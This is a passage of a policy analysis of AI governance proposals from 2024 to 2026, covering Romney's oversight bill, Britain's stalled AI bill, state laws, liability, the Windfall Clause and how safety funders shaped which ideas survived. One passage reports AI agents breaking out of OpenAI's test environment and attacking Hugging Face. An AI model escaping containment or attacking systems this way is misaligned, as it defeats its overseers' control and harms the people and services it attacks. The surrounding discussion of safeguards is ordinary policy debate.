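5. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary, and either would take up to 90 days.

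Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. Other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

The bill would also have introduced a modest form of compute monitoring by requiring owners of very large data centres to report the centres' locations. The threshold was a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Running at that theoretical maximum, a data centre would need about twelve days to train a model that the office covered.

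The sponsors had tried to make the bill acceptable to industry. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, compares the process to the government's review of foreign investments and promises a "presumption of approval". The bill made both the review and the prohibition optional, so a model would go ahead if officials did nothing. It also barred the reviewing office from requiring tests for any other danger, which would have excluded loss of control and all structural concerns.

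The Center for AI Policy praised the bill in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, and Americans for Responsible Innovation praised it too. But the Congress had fifteen days left, and Romney was retiring. AIP's page tracking the bill, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists only its introduction. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so this one would have lapsed whoever had won the presidential election.

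Romney seems to have known this, since he hoped the text would be a starting point for Congress and the "incoming administration". The sponsors had even put "American dominance" in the title, a month before Trump made dominance official policy. The turn from safety to innovation may explain why nobody took up the text. The other four sponsors stayed in the Senate, and none appears to have reintroduced the bill.

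### Compulsory testing before release

Licensing and Romney's office were both ways to make testing compulsory. Biden's order came closer to that than either, although no test result would have blocked a release. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to require regular reports, but had not finished it when Trump took office.

The turn to innovation did strand the duty to report, which had sponsors, a host department and legal force until Trump removed it with one signature. The duty was weak before then, but it was not failing. On the five-stage scale it fell from the last stage to roughly the third, since the draft rule still existed on paper.

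The institutes that Britain and the United States renamed in 2025 continued voluntary testing. Companies kept submitting models, partly because the tests were useful to them and partly because refusing might have looked bad. But Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the British institute in September 2026, and nothing required it to.

Testing became compulsory in Europe while governments were turning from safety to innovation. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 because the EU had passed the Act the year before. Powell and Jung list the Digital Omnibus, a package of November 2025, as easing the Act, so the shift affected Europe to some extent. But amending a statute takes a proposal, a negotiation and votes, whereas Trump revoked Biden's executive order within hours of his inauguration.

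### Britain's AI bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The plan behind it was narrow. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, promised a statutory code requiring AI companies to share test results (law firm Bird & Bird, *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*). In June he said Labour would put into law the standards already in the companies' voluntary code (quoted in Harbottle & Lewis, *The King’s Speech and the AI Bill*).

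Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* reports persistent rumours that the previous Conservative government had also been preparing to make safety assessments mandatory. The idea therefore had the support of a governing party with a Commons majority large enough to pass it, and possibly some sympathy from the opposition.

The UK government had still not published a draft of its proposed AI bill by the Paris summit in February 2025. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's legislative plans, mentioned requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but the briefing notes listed no AI bill and did not explain what one would contain.

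Anonymous Labour sources then told the Guardian that ministers were holding the bill back until at least the summer to please the Trump administration, as TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reported. According to Powell and Jung's timeline, the government had delayed the bill or dropped it from the session by June 2025. The King's Speech of May 2026 left it out, as IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* noted. The speech instead included reforms to particular sectors and "sandboxes", schemes that let companies try out AI products where existing rules would slow them down, according to Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026).

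The anonymous account is plausible and fits the dates, since Britain's bill stopped after Trump's return. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the bill was already making little progress before then. A government that badly wanted a short bill to make existing promises legally binding could have published one in the autumn of 2024.

| Proposal | Condition at the end of 2024 | What changed in 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
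|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licensing agency | A framework and two sponsors, but no bill | OpenAI's chief executive turned against it; the senators wrote a narrower testing bill | No statute |
| Romney's oversight office | Full text, with two weeks left to pass it | Romney retired, and nobody revived the bill | Lapsed |
| Duty to report test results | In force, with a permanent rule unfinished | Trump revoked it | Voluntary in the United States |
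| British AI bill | A manifesto promise, but no published text | Ministers postponed it | Government still considering its options |

### Proposals with no sponsor to lose

The 2025 turn to innovation cannot explain the neglect of ideas that nobody in government had backed. The Windfall Clause had gone four years without a signature when Trump won the 2024 election. No legislator had taken up Weil's proposal for punitive damages, and no government had adopted a design for an AI crisis hotline. The first full public statement of safeguards against power grabs came in April 2025, three months after the inauguration.

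Some of these ideas did better after the turn. Research on power grabs expanded during 2025, and the tax on AI companies' shares reached the Senate in June 2026, while Trump was talking about public stakes in AI companies. The administration opposed safety rules that slowed developers down but had no particular objection to owning part of an AI company, so other kinds of intervention were still possible.

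Liability proposals suffered setbacks both before and during the 2025 turn to innovation. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, before the presidential election, and the European Commission announced the withdrawal of its AI Liability Directive in February 2025, the month of Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit.

### The states carried on

State legislatures passed a record number of AI bills in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, even as the federal government changed direction. Texas, a Republican state, passed a law in June against AI systems that incite harm, violate constitutional rights or discriminate against protected groups. Newsom signed SB 53, California's disclosure law, on 29 September. New York's governor agreed to a similar law in December, the month Trump signed his order against state rules.

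The near-unanimous Senate vote in July suggests why. Hardly any senator wanted to be responsible for stopping states from protecting their residents when Congress had put nothing in place of the state rules. State bills also had different sponsors. Scott Wiener did not need a federal agency or a sympathetic president to pass SB 53, and he had a bill from the year before to revise.

The measures states adopted were mild by the standards of 2023. No state created a licensing agency like the one in Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, and the big laws in California and New York mainly require developers to publish and report information. The ideas that survived 2025 had already lost most of what companies disliked about them.

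### Britain in the autumn of 2026

Attention to AI safety returned in the summer of 2026, after AI agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Because this second opportunity for safety proposals has a clear starting date, it is a reasonable test of whether having a proposal already drafted helps it get adopted.

Britain had no draft AI bill to withdraw, and Parliament began asking for one. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee wanted to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate the others according to risk, because people harmed by an AI system often have no clear way to get redress. Its proposal is much broader than Labour's plan to regulate a few leading companies, and it focuses more on discrimination and privacy than on catastrophe.

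The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, was also behind a proposal to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The AI minister was no more specific about other legislation, writing to the chair of the Commons business committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

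In October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a long-term inquiry by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. Its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), appeared on 18 November and identified ten gaps in British safeguards. These included the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models or halt a release, and the absence of compulsory incident reporting. Kyle's promise would have covered the sharing of test results but little else on the list, so the committee now wants considerably more than Labour offered in 2024.

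The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets UK ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly against illegal AI-generated content, but by October 2026 they had made none (Rough 2026, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing). The wording makes this power an awkward basis for rules on dangerous models, though the Act shows that a short clause in a bill on another subject can pass when a dedicated AI bill cannot.

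Burnham has chosen to seek an international agreement first. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called this a "dangerous tipping point" (Self (2026), in *Burnham*). He also said there was evidence that AI had helped in a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He is clearly aware of the problem, so inattention can no longer explain the missing bill.

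### Did a finished draft help?

These cases give less support than one might expect to Kingdon's advice to have a solution ready. Romney's bill was the American proposal most ready to enact, with a host institution, a budget and sponsors from both parties. But Congress still had to pass it, and when the administration acted on dangerous models in June 2026, it used powers it already had.

Having a bill ready mattered more where the legislature was already willing to act. Wiener could bring back a revised bill within months of a veto. British ministers had promised legislation for two years but had nothing to introduce when MPs started demanding it. In Signé's terms, Britain's bill had its agenda window in 2024 but never reached a decision.

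Advocates can foresee the legislative calendar. The sponsors of Romney's bill spent months turning their framework into legislation, which then had two weeks to pass before the Congress ended. Burnham's preference for legislating after the G20 summit carries a similar risk. The G20's leaders meet in Manchester at the end of November 2027 and the present Parliament expires in July 2029, so a British bill that waited for the summit would have about nineteen months to become law, or less if Burnham called an early election.

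## How far did funders decide which proposals survived?

Advocates who miss one chance to change policy need funding to keep working until the next. Governments and AI companies pay people to test models, but hardly any had a reason to pay for work on AI coups or a windfall clause, so those subjects depended on a few private donors. If funders' interests explain which proposals survived, subjects missing from the donors' lists should have stalled, then revived when new donors took them up.

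### Who pays

Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, estimates in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million to AI safety work in 2025. That was roughly 72% of the total of about $566 million from all the listed donors. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, came next with $60 million, followed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund with $35 million and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, with $30 million. Many of the figures are guesses, and some grants appear twice.

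The money is less dispersed than the list of funders suggests. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz also paid for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. An applicant whom Coefficient rejected could apply to the Fund and have different judges, but some of the money would still be Moskovitz's.

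A single refusal mattered even more a few years ago. A footnote in an earlier version of Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* estimated that all giving aimed at catastrophic AI risk was probably under $200 million a year. Donors gave about $10 billion to fight climate change in 2022. Open Philanthropy also passed promising applications to more than 20 other philanthropists, but they did not act on most of its recommendations.

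Coefficient's share will probably shrink in 2026. Manifund expects it to give $1 billion of about $1.85 billion from all the listed donors, and part of that may go to other catastrophic risks. Foundations other than these donors also fund AI policy. MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* programme supports laws and enforcement that protect human rights, equity and accountability. A researcher working on AI and power could have applied there, although the Windfall Clause and the research on coups came mostly from people in circles that Open Philanthropy already funded.

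### Two calls for proposals

Open Philanthropy's call for AI governance work, which was open in 2024, listed six areas:

- technical governance, such as model evaluations and the monitoring of computing power;
- government policies, in enough detail for officials to carry them out;
- safety policies for AI companies;
- international governance;
- law, including liability and antitrust;
- strategic analysis and threat modelling.

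The list did not include sharing AI's gains or the concentration of power. Exceptional proposals on other subjects were eligible if they related to catastrophic risk. Researchers studying coups could argue that their work qualified, because the footnotes included disruption to global institutions and to the balance of power among the extreme risks.

Exceptions are harder to get when a funder has many applications to review. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that applications had overwhelmed its staff and that it would start rejecting some proposals it would previously have taken further. The call closed on 25 January 2026. According to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, staff would spend more time looking for critical gaps instead of waiting for applications.

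Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July 2026, covered a subject missing from the earlier list. It offered typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year, for 6 to 18 months, across twelve areas, including secret loyalties, AI that follows the law, mass surveillance and the chain of command for autonomous weapons. The ninth area, political economy, included work on new systems of taxation and redistribution. Longview also offered to pay individuals for about three months while they moved into the field, which addressed the shortage of people who understand both armies and AI training. It named former military officers, legal scholars and economists among the people it wanted.

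| Subject | Open Philanthropy's call | Longview's call | Furthest stage of uptake by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | Listed | Only for a few purposes | Fifth, in the European Union |
| Liability | Listed, under law | Not listed | Third for strict liability in the United States |
| International institutions | Listed | Only agreements on autonomous weapons | Fourth for a scientific panel; second for inspection |
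| Safeguards against power grabs | Not listed | The whole subject | Fourth for AI that refuses to help; first for military command |
| Sharing AI's gains | Not listed | Listed where it reduces the concentration of power | Third, as a Senate bill |

Being on Open Philanthropy's list was clearly not enough for a proposal to succeed. The examples of research it would like to fund included *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, a 2024 article that argued liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate. Money for liability research was therefore available, but American legislatures still did not adopt strict liability. Being on the list was not necessary either, since two law professors developed the tax on AI companies' shares with no known help from these donors, and it reached the Senate.

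A call for proposals advertises a funder's interests but doesn't record its grants. Manifund notes that Coefficient usually finds its grants through its own research, and Open Philanthropy funded the early work on AI-enabled coups without ever listing the subject. The two calls also had different purposes, and a specialised call naturally covers its subject better than a general one. But they do show what an applicant could expect. In 2025, someone who wanted to draft a windfall clause had to ask Open Philanthropy for an exception. By 2026 they could apply under Longview's ninth area, but only by arguing that the clause would help prevent extreme concentration of power. Longview asked applicants not to drift into "existing inequalities", so someone who proposed sharing wealth simply because it is fair still had no obvious place to apply.

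### Organisations that closed, and one that kept its donors

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Nick Bostrom worked and GovAI began, closed in April 2024 after 19 years because of decisions by the university, not its donors. The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining contracts. GovAI had left the university by then and survived. The institute had staff and generous supporters, but it depended on the faculty to keep operating.

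The Center for AI Policy, the Washington group that wrote model legislation for a licensing office, laid off most of its staff and ceased most operations in June 2025 for lack of money. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, had appealed to the public earlier that year, writing that traditional donors had declined to keep funding the group and that it would shut within 30 days without new support. It kept a small reserve for reviewing federal bills in confidence, and estimated that restarting would take about $150,000 a month for at least six months.

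That is $1.8 million a year, less than half of one percent of what Coefficient gave in 2025, so the cost cannot explain the refusals. Donors may have doubted the Center itself, which by its own staff's account hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs and lost two founding members early. Donors did not oppose all lobbying. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the Center, and Open Philanthropy had recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies on a wider range of AI issues. When the government began deciding in June 2026 which models companies could release, the group that had spent two years working out where a licensing office should sit had been mostly shut for a year.

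Forethought, which published the report on AI-enabled coups, kept its donors' confidence. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a baseline 2026 budget of $4.1 million for about 13 full-time staff and an expanded budget of $5.1 million for 16. Forethought had enough money to cover the baseline until mid-December 2026 and asked for $3.9 million to expand and to last until June 2027. Longview and Coefficient had evaluated it and were recommending it to other donors. This was strong support, but the baseline budget equalled only about 1% of Coefficient's giving in 2025, and Forethought also works on other subjects, such as the governance of space.

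Forethought's plans suggest that much of the subject still lacks an institutional home. Forethought, the best-supported group in the field, intended to help researchers detect secret loyalties and to work with companies on safeguards. It hoped to hand its work on the command of autonomous weapons to better-placed organisations, but did not name any. So it did not plan to press the military for new rules itself.

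Small, unusual projects lost a source of money too. The Long-Term Future Fund, which typically made grants of $10,000 to $150,000, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but about $1.2 million in 2025. It closed in August 2026. According to Manifund, its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, to businesses and for work close to policy. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, lists AI governance among its main interests but had published no grants by November.

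### Three researchers for every advocate

The Center's director blamed a wider imbalance between research and advocacy. In 2025 the director counted about 202 full-time researchers on AI governance in the United States and about 56 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The director used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorted people mostly by job title, counting managers who oversaw both kinds of work as half a researcher and half an advocate. The count excluded technical safety researchers, government employees and most professors.

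The estimate also left out the Center's own ten employees because they were about to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1, and accounting for researchers who also brief officials would lower it a little further. Including the many British researchers who write about American policy would raise it. The director did not publish the list of names, because some groups prefer not to be publicly associated with AI safety, but offered to consider sharing it with people who had a good reason to see it. Anyone could repeat the count from public websites, though they might classify some people differently. "At least three to one" is a fair reading of the count for spring 2025. Nobody has published a comparable count since, though a later essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, repeats the figure.

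That essay gives other evidence that advocacy is scarce. Only one of 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue mentioned "takeover", and fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned risks to humanity's existence. In 2023, companies had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society groups did. The essay blames donors who treat a repeated message as redundant, although politicians usually need to hear an argument many times before they act on it.

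American tax law pushes donors in the same direction. Gifts to an ordinary charity are tax-deductible, but the charity may do only limited lobbying. Under the spending test that many charities choose, a charity that spends $2 million a year may use up to $250,000 of it to lobby. A "social welfare" organisation, the legal form the Center used, may lobby without a fixed limit, but gifts to it are not deductible. For a donor whose deduction is worth 35 cents on the dollar, giving $1 million to a charity costs $650,000, while giving it to a social welfare organisation costs the full $1 million. Private foundations face a penalty tax if they earmark grants for lobbying. Longview, whose call had to serve charitable purposes, offered to pay for "educational communication with policymakers" and excluded anything partisan.

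The tax rules explain less than they seem to, because Open Philanthropy was able to give general support to both kinds of organisation and several orphaned policies did not require lobbying legislators. A charity could have written a sample windfall clause for company lawyers, minimum terms for outside researchers' access to models, or a draft antitrust letter for the Justice Department. Advocates for these ideas would have had to persuade companies and officials, whereas the limits on lobbying mostly concern legislation.

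Donors' staff may fund the kind of work they know. The Center's director reviewed the careers of grant staff at five large AI safety funders and counted the equivalent of 19 researchers and 5 political advocates, giving partial credit for short experience. That count also rests on one person's judgement, and the director had just been refused funding. The count fits the milder sense of "funders' interests", in which a donor passes over an idea because its staff are interested in something else.

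The shortage of advocates alone cannot explain why some proposals did better than others, because evaluations did better despite coming from the same field, with the same ratio of advocates to researchers. The shortage probably hurt licensing laws and strict liability most, because they needed a long campaign in Congress, whereas companies and governments could adopt evaluations without one. Few researchers worked on power grabs either, and moving them into advocacy before 2025 would have left little to advocate.

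### Money from AI companies

The largest new source of money for the neglected economic questions is the OpenAI Foundation, which is tied to an AI company. It committed $250 million to work on "secure and abundant economic futures", the Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* reported in June 2026. That would pay Forethought's baseline budget for about 60 years. The foundation now treats the economic transition as a separate programme from AI resilience, which covers dangers such as biological attacks and unsafe models. By June it was completing more than $130 million of grants for resilience.

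The foundation's wealth depends heavily on its 26% stake in OpenAI, which Sanders's bill would cut to 13%. At October 2025 prices, the foundation would lose $65 billion, about 260 times what it has promised for economic research. If OpenAI gave the public 5%, the foundation would lose about $6.5 billion. Research on retraining or wage insurance would not reduce its stake.

None of this shows that the foundation has steered anyone's conclusions. OpenAI helped to pay for the original Windfall Clause research, but paying for a paper is much cheaper than signing the contract it recommends. To look for influence, outsiders would need to see which questions receive grants. They cannot yet do so, because by 1 November the foundation had published no list of its resilience grants. It also had no way for AI safety researchers to apply.

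Independent donors have links to AI companies too. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who provides much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic also invested. Anyone who kept their shares has made a large gain, which a strict licensing law could reduce.

Simple self-interest explains the donors' behaviour poorly. Tallinn's published priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, all of which could hurt Anthropic. In October 2026 Coefficient announced that it and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, would by default give any shares they acquire by investing in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in its own AI policy grants. This removes most of the conflict,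 but Coefficient also supports that charity and presumably would not want the value of the charity's shares to collapse. Astralis, a newer fund, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

Even without a profit motive, a donor who knows and trusts a company's leaders may prefer voluntary safety policies to laws that treat those leaders as a danger. Open Philanthropy's six areas included "frontier company policy" but not research on companies' own power. Donors may also have chosen this focus because they thought companies could act sooner than Congress. Nobody has published the internal grant assessments that could show which explanation is right.

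Political money is even harder to trace. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises Public First Action, a group concerned with AI risk, for using a type of nonprofit that can hide its donors. The article finds this especially striking in comparison with the group's chief opponent, the industry-backed Leading the Future. Donors who hide their own role weaken their case that companies should be open about dangerous models.

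### Did funders lead or follow?

Funders had the most influence early on, when they decided what kinds of expertise the field would have. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes early support for scholarships, career advice and GovAI. It also describes grants to CSET and the Wilson Center to advise governments on subjects such as technological competition between great powers. When politicians became interested in AI in 2023, far more people were trained to brief them on chips and China than had studied how to tax AI companies.

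Established groups did take up economics, but mostly the parts they could measure. GovAI estimated that language models could directly affect an average of 17% of the tasks done by workers at American companies, and up to 47% once companies had partly built the models into their other software. It also found in a randomised trial that AI tools made people 34% to 140% more productive on most of the legal tasks it tested. These results help governments anticipate the change, but they don't settle who should own the gains.

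Donors funded early research on power grabs, then waited to do more. Open Philanthropy paid for the research that became the April 2025 report, so donors seem to have taken an interest before the subject was fashionable. Longview's large public call came more than a year later, after Trump's return, the report and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had made the danger easier to see. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers launched a €50 million fund whose subjects include power concentration and the verification of international agreements.

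Proposals to share AI wealth fared differently. Donors funded the Windfall Clause in 2020 and then let it lapse. Politicians and tax lawyers revived the broader idea. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million appeared in June 2026, in the same weeks that Sanders announced his bill. OpenAI had published its own plan for a public wealth fund that April, so the foundation may have been following the company as much as the senator.

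In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, the judges' preferences prevailed over the donor's plans. The fund had expected to distribute $2 million to $4 million through its "Freedom" track, but the track ended up with $31.2 million, more than twice as much as the main track. The track's name suggests concern about who will hold power, but it does not show what each grant paid for.

Donors had much less control over adoption. Governments created the UN's scientific panel, the Commerce Department restricted Fable with powers it already had, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI under old laws. A philanthropist could probably have paid for a finished windfall clause, a model liability bill or a full design for a crisis hotline with a few million dollars, but would have found it much harder to get a company to sign the clause, a Senate majority to vote for the bill or China to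 agree to answer the hotline.

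## Were these proposals overlooked, or rightly given low priority?

Donors could have paid for finished drafts of several neglected proposals, but spent their money elsewhere. Some people in the field think this was right, because researchers should produce many ideas and act on very few. Others accept that principle but doubt that anyone weighed these ideas before dropping them.

### The argument for filtering

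One reader responded to the 2025 catalogue of orphaned policies by arguing that the field should drop some ideas at every stage of development. A few policies probably do most of the good, so anyone who drafted every proposal would spend most of their time on ones that hardly matter. Some promising ideas also prove impractical or harmful on closer study.

The reader then rated the list, stressing that these were quick opinions from someone who did not work in policy. Three of the eleven seemed "robustly good": the antitrust waiver, the crisis hotline and compute monitoring. The reader thought the Windfall Clause was good too, but "not on the critical path". Visa reform might let in spies, and compulsory insurance might make developers careless because somebody else would pay. Industry standards might create a false sense of security. Companies would either give outside researchers access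 voluntarily or resist so hard that forcing them would not be worth the political effort.

Staff numbers strengthen this argument. The United States had about 56 full-time advocates in 2025. Dividing them evenly among the eleven proposals would have put about five on each and left nobody to work on testing or export controls. Experts also disagreed about which goals were worth pursuing, which gave advocates a good reason not to lobby for policies they were unsure would help. One grantmaker spent hundreds of hours discussing the options with veterans of the field and found very little consensus on which would do more good than harm, or even on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk.

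### The reply

The catalogue's author agreed that the field should propose five to ten times as many ideas as it drafts, and objected only to how people divided their time. Proposing an idea should take much less time than drafting one. If a proposal takes a month and a draft takes a year, a field that proposes ten ideas and drafts one will still spend more time on drafting. The author knew of no organisation that compared ideas, chose a few, wrote the legal text and took it to policymakers.

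The reader's ratings cover ten of the eleven policies and skip strict liability without explanation. The antitrust waiver got one of the best ratings, although the catalogue reports a consensus that companies are not very afraid of prosecution for discussing safety standards. Executives may use that fear as an excuse, so a waiver might change little.

Drafting can also reveal that an idea does not work. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, suggested banning autonomous weapons that weigh less than 400 grams, to prevent swarms that hunt people while still allowing weapons that destroy tanks. The figure seems to come from an 1868 declaration about exploding musket balls. Anyone drafting the treaty would have to deal with the fact that a manufacturer could avoid the ban by building a slightly heavier drone.

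Some researchers have compared ideas for AI governance. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, published in March 2023, asked 229 people with relevant knowledge how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, and 107 replied. A literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, sorts the field's problems, options and proposals. But neither the survey nor the review makes anyone responsible for drafting a bill.

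It is unclear who could choose among the proposals. Another reader complained that everyone in AI safety was pushing a separate idea, and wanted groups to unite behind "red lines", limits that even rival states might accept. The catalogue's author had tried to coordinate American advocates and found this helped only somewhat, because the organisations have different funders, principles and interests.

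The reply is right that the field had no reliable way to separate good proposals from bad ones. Some of the neglected proposals may still not have deserved more effort, since a field can neglect a bad idea by accident.

### Four questions

Four questions help to separate the proposals that deserved more work from those that did not:

- Was the problem real when people made the proposal?
- Was there an action that someone could take?
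- Would early action have done harm?
- Did preparation have value even if nobody adopted the proposal?

A fair answer uses only what people could have known at the time.

| Proposal | Real problem? | Possible action? | Harm from acting early? | Value without adoption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Possible but remote in 2020 | Write a contract and ask a company to sign | Some, if managers controlled the money | Modest |
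| Safeguards against power grabs | Serious, though the necessary AI did not exist | Draft command rules; develop audits later | Some, from publishing detailed scenarios | High |
| Strict liability | Yes | Draft state bills and support test cases | Some, if lawsuits distorted safety work | Modest |
| International inspection | Yes | Develop methods, but no state would host inspectors | Considerable, if governments rushed it | High |

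### The Windfall Clause

In 2020 no AI company was close to owing anything under the Windfall Clause, and O'Keefe and colleagues were unsure that companies should sign it. Signing might also have done harm. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mainly benefit the companies' managers. A chief executive might go from receiving a few per cent of the profits to directing how the company gave away perhaps half of them, which would be a stronger incentive to win the race.

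Readers objected that the 2020 design sends the money to a trust that the company does not control. The critic replied that no company had set up such a trust, and that managers would presumably have much say over its make-up. The 2026 evidence supports the critic. Anthropic writes in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it chose a wholly owned company for its new fund so that it could switch between forms of giving, such as grants to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups. It did rule out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

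Another objection is that the clause would discourage investment. One critic calculated that a corporate tax of about 25% and the clause's top rate of 50% would together cut a project's return from 20% to 5%. But the top rate applies only to profits above a tenth of world output. In the 20% bracket, the same project would return 11%, and no company has reached either bracket.

Delay may also have done less harm than the clause's supporters feared. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a game-theory paper from 2021, models companies racing to build very powerful AI. When everyone's abilities are public, joining late is often rational in more cases than joining early. The model also implies that early signatories would not want to break their promise once they learned more about the competition. These results supported waiting, although directors' legal duties to shareholders would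 still make a late signature harder.

The best argument for more work is that drafting a sample contract was cheap. On O'Keefe and colleagues' 2019 assumptions, a signature from their example company was worth about $650 million to the eventual recipients. If drafting took a lawyer one year and cost $300,000, it would have been worth the money if it raised the chance of one such signature by about 0.05 percentage points. Allowing for Jan Leike's doubts about enforcement might halve that value, but drafting would still have been worthwhile if it raised the chance by about 0.1 percentage points.

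The work was also useful in ways other than being adopted. A commenter on *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* says Leike's critique helped inspire their thinking about AI that follows the law, which is now one of the proposed safeguards against power grabs.

It was probably right not to campaign heavily for the clause, but fairly clearly a mistake to leave it without a sample contract and, apparently, never to ask a company to sign.

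### Safeguards against power grabs

The case for waiting is that researchers in 2018 could not have tested for secret loyalties in models that did not yet exist. Many of them also considered misaligned AI more urgent, and if AI systems took control themselves, it would hardly matter which humans had sought it. Open Philanthropy sensibly funded the research on coups as the danger became easier to describe.

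This defence works for audits but not for rules about who commands military systems. A requirement that several officers approve an order does not depend on how a model works, and lawyers could have drafted one soon after Dafoe named lasting totalitarianism as a major risk. Armed forces also take years to buy and install new systems, so the rules need to come early.

Early work would also have given researchers time to find their own mistakes. In LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, researchers concede a "significant limitation" of their earlier proposal that government AI systems should have to follow the law. Laws have gaps that a clever AI system will be good at finding, and an official could legally use the system to exploit them. If Congress had enacted the earlier proposal during a crisis, it might have discovered this limitation only when a president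 took advantage of it.

The lack of drafts did harm during Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, because the only limits under discussion were one company's contract terms. Congress might have ignored a bill on command rules anyway, since the dispute set the President against a company that many of his allies distrusted.

People in the field therefore seem to have overlooked the command rules (moderate confidence). The seven years after Dafoe's agenda were the best time to write them. There is low confidence that earlier spending on audits would have helped much.

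### Strict liability

Strict liability was not overlooked. The Brookings Institution proposed applying product liability law to AI as early as 2019, and California legislators considered a milder version of Weil's proposal in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed.

Some critics are wary of liability too. In a discussion of *What I would do if I were working on AI governance*, one worried that lawsuits could come to dominate companies' safety decisions and crowd out the question of what is actually safe. The reply was that this would still be much better than the present situation, because adjusting liability rules that companies already respond to should be easier than persuading companies to build, from nothing, a process that can stop a release.

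The disagreement depends on how lawmakers would adjust the rules. Weil's own example, a cheap patch that stops only small accidents, shows that the critic's worry is realistic. Someone would have to notice the distortion and correct it. Given their record on tort law, American legislatures might respond to a poorly targeted rule by weakening it.

More preparation could still have helped the courts. The catalogue recommended that supporters write in local law reviews, since judges and legislators are more likely to accept a reform with support in the legal profession. Such articles take few resources and need no governor's signature. Someone hurt by an AI agent could then ask a judge to adopt a rule that lawyers in that state had already discussed.

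Legislators chose to give strict liability low priority, even if that judgement was doubtful. Model bills for fifty states would probably not have changed the result before 2026, though confidence is only moderate because nobody tried them. Weil's formula for punitive damages could reasonably wait until simpler liability rules had passed.

### International inspection

An effective inspectorate would have needed American and Chinese consent in 2023, and a rushed one might have leaked secrets or relied on thresholds that soon went out of date. Countries that signed would also have had reasons to cheat, for instance by secretly training models above the agreed size, or to cut their safeguards so they could catch up with a rival.

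These are good reasons not to spend years lobbying for a treaty that no major government wants, but weaker reasons to put off developing inspection methods. Governments cannot invent a reliable method in the few months after a crisis. The IAEA needed years to adopt its first safeguards document, even though it began with a technology that physicists already knew how to measure.

LawAI recommends a strategy called "radical optionality", in which governments would aggressively adopt the policies that make AI safer without significantly hindering innovation, so that they can still make good decisions when they know more. Research on verification seems to fit this strategy. A method for checking data centres would not commit anyone to a treaty, and a single government could use it to enforce its own laws.

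We can be fairly confident that a treaty campaign was rightly given low priority. Preparing for negotiations deserved more priority than it got, but this is much less certain because most of the benefit depends on there being a real chance that Washington and Beijing will someday negotiate seriously.

### What was ready in 2026

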